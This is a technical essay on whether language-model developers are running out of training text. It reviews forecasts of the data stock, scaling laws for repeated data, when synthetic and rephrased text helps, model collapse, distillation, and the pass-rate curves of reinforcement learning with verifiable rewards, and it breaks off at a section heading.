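In 2022 Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. They later postponed the date, Epoch AI explains in a post, because carefully filtered web text had turned out to work well and because developers could train on the same text several times, which enlarged the effective stock two- to fivefold.

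The newer forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper estimates a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion. The whole web, including closed platforms and private messages, might hold 3,100 trillion, but using the private part would violate people's privacy and probably bring lawsuits.

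Much of the indexed web is junk or duplicates. The team estimated that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model, then multiplied that amount to allow for repeated passes, giving an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, so on that trend they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The published forecast, which also allows for limits on compute, has a median of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032. The 400 trillion tokens already include repetition, so the fact that text can be reused is not a reason to expect a later date.

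Since the 2024 paper, estimates of the stock of human text have changed less than views about its consequences. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text and expects developers to reach the limit soon. In *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest models of 2025. Under the Chinchilla rule that text should grow with the square root of compute, they would need about 32 times as much text. Epoch AI calls this challenging but surmountable with synthetic data and multimodal data such as video. That is more hopeful than the 2024 paper, which estimated that images and video were equivalent to about 1,650 trillion text tokens and judged this too little to prevent a bottleneck.

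Whether text is already scarce depends heavily on how small a model developers want. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Villalobos and colleagues assume, a training run of 10^26 FLOPs needs only 18 trillion tokens, though the published Chinchilla constants give 50 trillion. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOPs. But a developer who uses 100 times as many tokens per parameter, to get a smaller model that is cheap to run, needs ten times as much text for the same compute, or 180 trillion tokens. That is close to the top of the 50 to 200 trillion tokens that remain of the indexed web after filtering and before any repetition.

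### What another pass is worth

A full pass through the training text is called an epoch, and for years developers of large language models mostly stopped after one. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) to measure what further passes add. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters and were trained for up to 1,500 epochs. In one set of runs, the team held compute constant and replaced some of the new text with repeated text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

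To describe how further passes lose value, the team replaced D in the Chinchilla law by an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U · r\* · (1 − e^(−r / r\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, r the number of repetitions after the first pass, and r\* a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are then equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and sixteen passes to one over 10.5 times as much. Repetition therefore increases the effective supply of text, but even endless repetition can't raise it above about 16 times the real supply.

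"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also fitted a similar discount for models that are large relative to their text, and found that extra parameters lose value faster than extra passes. In a test with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommends, trained for more passes, reached a lower loss than a model of the recommended size. Mixing in computer code helped as much as doubling the text, even on tests that involved only natural language.

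### A fixed corpus with ten and a hundred times the compute

The table gives the reducible loss at larger compute budgets, under the original Chinchilla constants, for a developer who has trained a 117-billion-parameter model once on 14 trillion tokens, using 10^25 FLOPs, and can find no more text. With one pass, all the additional compute goes into a larger model. With repetition, the developer divides it between model size and passes to minimise the loss, using Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for effective data to estimate what the repeated text is worth.

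| Compute (FLOPs) | Unlimited new text | 14 trillion tokens, one pass | 14 trillion tokens, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.155 | 0.155 | – |
| 10^26 | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.110 (3 passes) |
| 10^27 | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0.080 (9 passes) |

With a hundred times the compute, a developer who doesn't repeat text gets 70% of the improvement that new text would have allowed, and needs a 12-trillion-parameter model to do it. No model trained on a single pass can get below 0.085. With nine passes, a 1.3-trillion-parameter model gets 96% of the improvement. The calculation leaves out the discount for oversized models, which would worsen the one-pass results most.

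On these numbers, the data limit hardly matters for another factor of 100. But the formula for effective data is optimistic because it assumes that an additional pass never does harm. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, some models began to memorise their training text, and their loss on held-out text rose midway through training. The formula badly underestimated the final loss of those runs, for example after 44 passes.

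Lovelace and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty for repetition to the law, after training models of up to a billion parameters with as many as 15 repetitions. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the penalty more directly. For each repeated run they trained a model of the same size for the same number of steps on text that was all new. The difference in loss depended almost entirely on one quantity:

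z = r · N / U

N is again the number of parameters. Repetition increases the loss more when the model sees each token more often and when there is less distinct text per parameter. The additional loss was about 0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte of text.

Applied to the table, this formula gives a penalty for three passes that is too small for Chai and Xiong's experiments to detect. For nine passes, the penalty is 0.014 bits per byte, or about 0.04 in the table's units if a token has four bytes. The run at 10^27 FLOPs would then end at about 0.117 instead of 0.080, which is worse than the run with a tenth of the compute. The two laws agree about the first tenfold increase in compute but not the second. Neither has been tested near this scale. Chai and Xiong's largest model had 361 million parameters, so this calculation extrapolates their formula to a model about 3,600 times larger.

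With half a billion distinct tokens, though, the fitted loss for their small models is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Within the range they tested, any additional compute raises the loss, whether it goes into parameters or passes.

Chai and Xiong also measured how much new text would have given the same result as the repeated text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. Over eight passes, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 of a new one when training used 300 tokens per parameter, and nothing when it used five. The older formula gives 0.80 in both cases. This dependence on tokens per parameter helps explain why researchers had reported such different limits. With the supply fixed at one billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. When the text grew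 along with the model, the best number hardly changed. A frontier developer who has run out of new text has a fixed supply, so the best number of passes will fall with each larger model.

Replaying one portion of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading out the same number of repeats. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* covers text that recurs within an otherwise fresh corpus, as some always does after deduplication. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, when a moderately sized part of the corpus recurred many times, and smaller when a large part recurred a few times or a tiny part very often.

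### Training methods that need less text

All of these laws describe repeating text with a more or less standard recipe. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go on a fixed corpus if compute is unlimited and the recipe can change. They trained on 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, more passes and more parameters eventually made the model worse, and the lowest loss they reached was 3.75.

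They first changed the weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so makes memorising harder. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. When they tuned this and other settings for each model size, the loss fell steadily as the model grew, towards a fitted limit of 3.43. They then trained several models independently on the same text and averaged their predictions. This ensemble did better than a single model with the same total number of parameters, perhaps because each member picks up on different features of the text. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 as the number of members and the size of each kept increasing.

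The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That estimate relies on one extrapolation built on another, but the standard recipe would still need 3.75 times as much text to match the best ensemble the team actually trained, which combined five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. Because an ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, the team also had one generate text and trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The small model had an eighth of the ensemble's parameters and kept 83% of its advantage.

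It is unclear how far the fivefold advantage carries over to a corpus of trillions of tokens. The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves for the different recipes fell at nearly the same rate. That would mean the advantage persists, but it is a long extrapolation from four corpus sizes. A test on an existing 3-billion-parameter model showed a larger gain. Eight copies, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens got 39.2%. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of that gain comes from better tuning, because the run on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, and a smaller batch size (the amount of text per weight update) alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

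Later papers have found smaller gains or refined the scaling laws. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random parts of the input during training, a technique from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked text. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, and it made the finished model no more expensive to run. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing next-token models with diffusion models where text is scarce. Xu and colleagues also argue that the Chinchilla law has the wrong form for repeated text, because it adds separate terms for model size and data and so leaves out how the two interact. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, similarly objects that the law does not distinguish the number of examples a model has seen from the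 number of distinct examples available. Bryant's replacement lets a developer include a price for data, and as that price rises, the optimal choice shifts toward smaller corpora and more passes.

### Is data the binding limit?

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text by 3%. At that pace, a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule needs twice as much text every year. Once the stock is used up, methods would have to double the value of each token every year to replace new text. At that rate, the 5.17-fold gain would last a little over two years, and the 1.3-fold gain about four and a half months. The argument that improving data efficiency will make up for the shortage therefore holds only if researchers keep finding such gains.

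Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that there will be enough data. Forethought defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. Researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment, so it argues that a fixed stock does not slow the search for better methods. It accepts that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from scaling pretraining somewhat, and it treats gaps in coverage as a separate problem. Existing text hardly records some skills, such as the steps an expert takes to build a financial model, so repeating that text would not supply them.

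The weak point in the reply is that much of what counts as software progress may have come from better data. In Patel and Han's experiments, better text collections contributed more than better model recipes. The collection they used for 2019 had only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the later ones drew on scrapes of the whole web, an expansion that can't be repeated. Developers can still filter more strictly, but that leaves less text, so models have to train on the same text more times. Patel and Han warn that if model-written text adds little, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, though they say they have no particular reason to expect this.

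Even the gain from better model recipes is weak evidence about data efficiency, because Patel and Han held compute fixed and did not measure how little text each recipe needs. A better test would train recipes from successive years on the same small corpus, each with as much compute as it can use, and compare the losses they approach. If the newer recipes needed half as much text each year, data efficiency would be doubling annually, as the optimists claim. Kim and colleagues' experiment provides the method, but it compares recipes from a single paper and so doesn't show a trend.

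The published losses give only indirect evidence about whether text is running short. In Cotra and Denain's fit, OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before, which is hard to reconcile with a text shortage that already outweighs every other factor. The faster fall is compatible with a shortage that OpenAI has worked around by repeating text, buying private data or generating text with models. OpenAI has not disclosed how many distinct tokens it trained its models on or how often it repeated them.

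## Synthetic data: when model-written text helps and when it stops helping

A developer who runs short of human text can have a model write as much more as compute allows, but more tokens do not always carry more information. The value of synthetic data depends largely on whether the model's writing or the developer's selection added new information.

### Where new information enters

| Kind of synthetic data | How developers make it | Where new information enters |
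|---|---|---|
| Rephrased human text | A model rewrites a web page, for example as questions and answers | The human source, plus anything the rewriter adds |
| Distilled text | A stronger model writes text for a weaker one | The data and training behind the stronger model |
| Unfiltered output | A model writes freely and the developer trains on all of it | Nowhere |
| Checked output | A model makes many attempts and a program keeps those that pass | The checker's verdicts |

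These kinds of synthetic data overlap. Developers usually use a separate model to rephrase text, and that model may add information that isn't in the source, so rephrased text often involves some distillation.

Suppose a model never learned when a certain bridge opened and assigns a probability of one third each to 1931, 1932 and 1933. If it writes 3,000 articles about the bridge, each date will appear in about 1,000 of them, and a successor trained on them will still assign each date a probability of about one third. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which implies that text a model writes from its own weights can hold no more information about the world than the weights do, and the weights can hold no more than the training data.

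The mathematics of training leads to the same conclusion. Each document x pushes the weights in the direction ∇ log p(x), which makes that document more likely. Averaged over everything the model could write, these pushes cancel, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇ p(x) = ∇ 1 = 0

A finite sample of the model's own output therefore moves the weights only by random error.

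A checker, however, can add information that the model lacked. If a program looks up the bridge in an archive and keeps only the articles with the correct year, it adds log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Unit tests do the same for code, and RL with verifiable rewards relies on the same kind of check. A tool such as a search engine adds information by putting its results into the text, and a stronger teacher model adds what it learned from its own data.

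The theorem limits what a text contains, but a model rarely extracts everything from its training text. Kim and colleagues' ensemble was trained only on a fixed corpus, yet the text it generated helped a small model learn more from that corpus. Model-written text can also state conclusions that follow from known facts, so the next model doesn't have to derive them.

### How rare cases disappear

If developers keep training models on unfiltered model output, random errors build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its output varies little and bears little resemblance to that data.

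Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 human-written documents, of which 900 cover common subjects and 100 each cover a different rare subject. The model learns these frequencies perfectly, so it writes about each rare subject 0.1% of the time. The developer then trains the next model only on 1,000 new documents written by the first.

The chance that none of the 1,000 new documents covers a particular rare subject is 0.999^1000, or 37%. About 37 of the 100 rare subjects therefore disappear in the first generation, and later models can't recover them, because nothing in their training text mentions them. Some of the surviving subjects get two or three documents by chance and are safer for a while, but those with one document face the same 37% risk in the next generation.

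| Generation | Rare subjects left, on average | Documents per surviving subject |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 63 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 47 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 37 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 27 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 16 | 6.3 |

On average, rare subjects still make up 10% of the documents after ten generations, so a developer who monitored only that total would miss the loss. All of the loss in this example comes from sampling, since every model learned its data perfectly. Real models also introduce errors because their capacity is limited and their training is imperfect.

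If the developer keeps the 1,000 human documents and adds the new ones to them, the 37 subjects that got no new document each drop from one document in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The next model still trains on them, and none can ever disappear from the data.

### The dispute over model collapse in 2024

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which improved its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the articles, and trained the next model on the resulting dataset, which was the same size as the original. Perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points in later generations when the team kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of it each time. By the ninth generation of one run,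 a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The team generated text with beam search, which selects highly probable continuations, so rare wording probably disappeared faster than it would have with plain random sampling.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers do not discard their old data. They trained series of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size. The loss rose from one generation to the next when the new dataset replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the team added it to the previous data. Accumulating data also gives later models more text, so they ran a control in which purely synthetic datasets grew at the same rate. Those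 models still got worse, though more slowly.

They explained the difference with a simple linear model in which each generation adds some sampling error. If new data replace the old, the errors add up as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, without limit. If data accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total, and its effect on the squared error shrinks as 1/n². The errors then add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65. In the control, they add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit but very slowly.

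The experiment is a better model of how developers work, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its "human" text, the TinyStories dataset. Accumulation also worked less well for a model that generates images of faces. Its error still rose over the generations, though much more slowly than when the team replaced the data.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) then proved for simplified models that mixing in human data does not generally prevent model collapse. Unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, an extra error remains however much data the developer adds. The paper also found that collapse is worse in larger models when synthetic and human data differ significantly. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) notes that 1% synthetic data was enough to cause collapse in a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories.

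The two results are compatible because the teams mean different things by collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing over successive generations of models, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean one that stops falling as the training data grows. Suppose human text mentions a subject in 0.1% of documents and model-written text mentions it in 0.05%. A model trained on equal amounts of both will settle at 0.075%, whether it is trained on a million documents or a trillion. The error is bounded but permanent, and on a loss curve it would look like a higher irreducible loss. It may be very small, since with a synthetic share of 1% the model would settle at 0.0995%.

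### How much rephrased text to use

Kang and colleagues looked for this raised floor in more realistic pretraining. They trained over 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a separate Chinchilla law to each mixture of web text and synthetic text. A 7-billion-parameter model had generated the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages or writing textbook chapters from scratch.

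Rephrased text showed no sign of collapse. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Almost every mixture also had a lower estimated irreducible loss than pure web text. But training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse, which is consistent with the collapse papers. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was near 30%.

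The result is probably due partly to the baseline, which was unfiltered web text. Rewriting a badly written page as clean prose improves it, whereas in the theory of collapse, human text is the ideal that synthetic text falls short of.

Kang and colleagues also treated the rephrasing as free. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, charge for it:

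C = 6ND + 4 · N_r · R · D

The first term is the usual training compute. In the second, N_r is the size of the rewriter and R is the share of rewritten text. If the rewriter is as large as the new model, a rewritten token takes two thirds more compute than a human-written one. With a fixed rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters, this extra compute matters less as the new model grows. For general text, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to 32% at 10^22, where the fitted curve levels off. For mathematics and code, it rose to 100%.

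The team then trained 22-billion-parameter models with 10^22 FLOPs. The table shows some of their losses in bits per byte, next to those of the rewriter, which was trained with about ten times as much compute.

| Test text | Human text only | 32% rewrites | The rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Research papers | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
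| Code in 100 languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Roberts and colleagues emphasise that the model trained with rewrites beats its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources. But the model trained only on human text also beats the rewriter on six of those ten, so the rewrites were needed on only four. They made little difference on ordinary web pages and helped most on code, which accounts for a third of the average gain. The gain on code looks like distillation, because the rewriter was trained on large code collections that the other model's web text lacked. Even with the rewrites, that model remained well behind the rewriter on code.

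This may help resolve a disagreement with Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, who expect paraphrasing to become useless for models of 7 billion parameters or more (*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, 2026). Like Muennighoff and colleagues, they replace D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data. Here it is D + η · S, where S is the number of paraphrased tokens and each is worth a fraction η of a new token. As S grows, η · S again approaches a ceiling, but this ceiling depends on the size of the model and of the corpus. The next table, calculated from their fitted constants, gives the ceiling as a multiple of the human corpus when that corpus has 20 tokens per parameter.

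| Model size (parameters) | Most that paraphrasing can add | Most that repetition can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 18 | 11 |
| 600 million | 0.7 | 4 |
| 7 billion | 0.03 | 1.5 |

For a model with 7 billion parameters, unlimited paraphrasing would help only as much as adding 3% more human text, and simple repetition would help far more. But the largest model in the experiments had 600 million parameters, so the last row is a long extrapolation.

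Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against the forecast. Both teams used the same 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, but Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis measured loss on held-out text from the same collection as the training text, whereas Roberts and colleagues included many sources unlike their training text. On familiar web text, the gain at 22 billion parameters was indeed close to zero. Paraphrasing may well stop helping large models with what their corpus already covers but still pass on knowledge that the rewriter acquired elsewhere.

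A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues removes most of that outside knowledge. They limited the human text to 5 billion tokens and trained each rewriter on that text alone, with as many parameters as the model it would write for. To teach the rewriters to follow instructions, they used only 7 million tokens of a stronger model's rewrites. When models trained only on the human text, their loss began to rise after three passes. Mixing in rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run on human text at every model size, up to 3 billion parameters, even counting the compute used for rewriting. The rewrites added little new information, so the models must have learned more from the same documents by also seeing them reworded. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also reports gains without distillation, for models of up to 2 billion parameters trained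 on a tenth of the recommended amount of text.

### Learning from a stronger teacher

Distillation can pass on more than text. The teacher can also supply its full set of probabilities for each next token. After "I really like", the student then learns how likely the teacher considered "chocolate", "coffee" and every other token, instead of only which one came next. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters in this way and fitted a law of the form

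L_S = L_T + g · (A / N^a + B / D^b)^c

L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's, N the student's size and D the number of tokens used for distillation. The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student. As the student and its data grow, the last term vanishes and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. Some students reached a lower loss than their teachers, so the teacher's loss is not a strict limit.

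A better teacher lowers L_T but can raise g, because a weak student has trouble imitating it. Beyond some point, a stronger teacher therefore produces a worse student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the best teacher changes with the student's training budget, so the gap depends on more than model size.

Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary pretraining always catches up with distillation if the student has enough compute or text, and that the amount needed grows with the student's size. Distillation is more efficient below that point, but only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A developer who has to train a teacher for a single student would do better to put all the compute into the student. Distillation is therefore an efficient way to make smaller models from a frontier model, but it offers much less to a developer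 whose best available teacher is the model it wants to surpass.

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, put a number on where returns fall when the teacher supplies only text. They took 520,000 mathematical web documents, had one large model write questions based on them and had another, with 72 billion parameters, write the answers. This gave 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens, on which they trained three existing models further. They fitted the error rate on the MATH benchmark with

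error = E + B / (D₀ + D^b)

D is the number of synthetic tokens, and D₀ is what the model had already learned before this training. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3% accuracy, close to the prediction from smaller runs. By extrapolation, it would reach 81.6% with 300 billion tokens but only 83.2% with 4 trillion, so the team says gains level off near 300 billion.

This figure is about 67 times the largest amount the team used, though people quote it as a limit on synthetic data. The extrapolated curves also cross. At a trillion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model would score 83.1% and the 8-billion-parameter model 82.6%, although the larger model was 11 points ahead in the last real measurement. At least one of the fitted ceilings is probably wrong. Even if both are right, they apply to one kind of mathematics training on one benchmark. Nobody checked the teacher model's answers,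 so a ceiling could partly reflect its mistakes.

### What developers disclose

Some developers pretrain on synthetic data and others avoid it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a 2026 reasoning model, reports that the company pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of human text, used no text from language models and tried to remove AI-generated pages from its web data. The company's stated reason is that capabilities imitated from another model are harder to steer and to build on in later RL. The finished model scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A strong reasoning model therefore does not need synthetic pretraining text, but without a matched model that used such text, nobody can tell how leaving it out affected performance.

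Microsoft's earlier Phi models relied heavily on textbook-style synthetic text. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers considered synthetic text most useful for reasoning at large training budgets, where web text brings diminishing returns. They also acknowledged that it came with weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts. Meta has described training on synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage after initial pretraining. According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation during pretraining benefited Google's Gemma and Gemini models and Apple's models.

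Openly published rewrites have also become plentiful. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, rewriters and source texts and uses the best combination to produce a collection of 486 billion tokens. That is large for a research dataset but less than 2% of the amount of text Microsoft used. OpenAI and Anthropic published their losses without saying what share of the text was model-written, so those losses can't show whether synthetic data contributed to the fall in 2026.

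### What determines when returns start to fall

The variety of the source material matters more than the number of tokens a model writes from it. Qin, Dong and colleagues tested this by generating up to 300,000 questions from just 2,000 documents. Accuracy soon levelled off when a model rephrased about 6,500 questions extracted from the documents, but it was still rising at 150 questions per document when the model wrote questions combining concepts from one or more documents. A rephrased question usually has the same solution as the original, whereas a new combination requires the teacher model to work out a new solution.

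Rewriting can also lose information. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web documents averaged 1,243 tokens and their rewrites as encyclopedia articles averaged 708, partly because the researchers capped the length of the rewrites. They kept the original documents in the training mix.

A stronger rewriter helps only up to a point. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three sizes rephrase the same pages. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was better for training than text from the 3-billion-parameter model, but text from the 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion model's, and it was worse when the models were prompted for polished prose. For rephrasing, the rewriter's knowledge of subjects missing from the corpus seems to matter more than its size, as the gains on code in Roberts and colleagues' experiment suggest.

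When model-written text is checked before training, the point where returns start to diminish depends on how the checker's error rate compares with the model's success rate. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 83% of accepted answers are correct on problems the model solves in 20% of its attempts, but only 17% are correct on problems it solves in 1% of its attempts. A checker that accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers would raise that 17% to 91%. A weak checker fails first on the hardest problems, which are the ones the model could learn the most from.

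The best share of human text depends on its quality and on what would replace it. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of textbook-style synthetic data was often below 5% in small runs and generally stayed below the best share of rephrased text in larger ones. Roberts and colleagues found that rewrites of a different web collection helped less, perhaps because its human text was already better. But when human text was scarce, the best share of rewrites for their 3-billion-parameter model rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the corpus to 71% with enough for 24. With that much compute, the alternative to a rewrite was another pass over a human document the model had already seen.

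## Reinforcement learning: the S-shaped curve and its ceiling

In RL with verifiable rewards, the model generates attempts and a checker grades them, so a developer can add compute without finding more human text. The pass rate usually climbs quickly and then levels off. Several teams have fitted formulas to this pattern, but the formulas predict different pass rates at higher compute.

### One training step

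Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close relative. In the standard setup of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, each step takes 48 mathematics problems, and the model makes 16 attempts at each, or 768 rollouts in all. A program compares the final answers with the known ones and rewards the correct attempts. Training then works out an advantage for each attempt, which measures how much better it did than the other attempts at the same problem:

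advantage = (reward − average reward for the problem) / standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. Most recipes also limit how far one update can change a token's probability. The updated model then tries the next batch of problems.

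If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This hardly ever happens when the model solves a problem half the time. But if its success rate is 1%, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time, and if its success rate is 99%, all 16 succeed just as often. As training goes on, more problems become easy, and the model never solves many of the rest. A growing share of the rollouts is then wasted, which is one reason to expect diminishing returns from RL on a fixed set of problems.

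Developers can reduce the waste. If a model makes 128 attempts instead of 16 at a problem it solves 1% of the time, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Microsoft AI makes 16 attempts first and continues to 128 only if between 5% and 80% of those 16 succeed.

### The curve

As a reminder, the sigmoid gives the pass rate R after an amount C of RL compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

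R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling and C_mid the compute at the halfway point. The role of B, the steepness, is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

The left side is the gain made so far divided by the gain still to come. Doubling the compute doubles this ratio if B is 1 and quadruples it if B is 2. The table shows both cases for a model that starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6.

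| Compute | Pass rate, B = 1 | Pass rate, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ of C_mid | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| C_mid | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 × C_mid | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 16 × C_mid | 0.58 | 0.60 |

With B = 1, the first three units of compute after C_mid add 12 percentage points, the next 12 add 5.6, and the 48 after that add 1.7. A larger B concentrates the gains in a narrower range of compute, so the run scores lower before the midpoint and higher after it than a run with B = 1.

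Far beyond the midpoint, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to 1 / C^B. The reducible loss in pretraining also follows a power law, but it falls by only about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, so pretraining can keep yielding small gains over many orders of magnitude. The same study's ScaleRL recipe has a fitted B of 1.92, which means a tenfold increase late in the run removes about 99% of the remaining gap. An RL run with a fixed recipe has therefore nearly reached its ceiling at ten times C_mid.

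### Predicting the end of a run

The ScaleRL team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing this curve. Most runs used an 8-billion-parameter model, which the team first fine-tuned on worked reasoning and then trained with RL on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the team measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection.

The team compared individual design choices in runs of roughly 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into ScaleRL. It then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and finally trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. DeepSeek used as many GPU-hours, on an older type of GPU, to train its reasoning model R1-Zero with RL.

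A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the long run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the next 50,000 hours followed the prediction closely. The team left out the first 1,500 hours, when the pass rate rises fast and does not yet follow the curve. For Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its weights for each token), a fit to 16,000 hours predicted the scores up to 45,000. For the 16,000-hour runs, a fit to the first 8,000 hours was enough to predict the rest.

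These forecasts are less impressive than the doubling of compute suggests. According to the fitted constants, the model in the long training run had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. The other forecasts also started from about 90%. By then the curve is flattening near its ceiling, which makes the ceiling easier to estimate. Ceilings estimated from the early comparisons between design choices are less certain because those runs were much shorter. A run with ScaleRL's constants has made only about 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 hours.

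Even so, the team could use the long run to compare formulas. It also fitted a power law with a ceiling, the form researchers use for pretraining, to the period from 1,500 to 50,000 hours. This fit predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. When the team started the fit at 5,000 hours, the predicted ceiling dropped to 0.74. The power law gave the right value only when the team fitted it to the later part of the run, from about 30,000 to 60,000 hours. The sigmoid gave 0.645 from both starting points. Three repeats of a shorter run had ceilings within 0.015 of a common value, so the team treats differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

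### Which changes raise the ceiling
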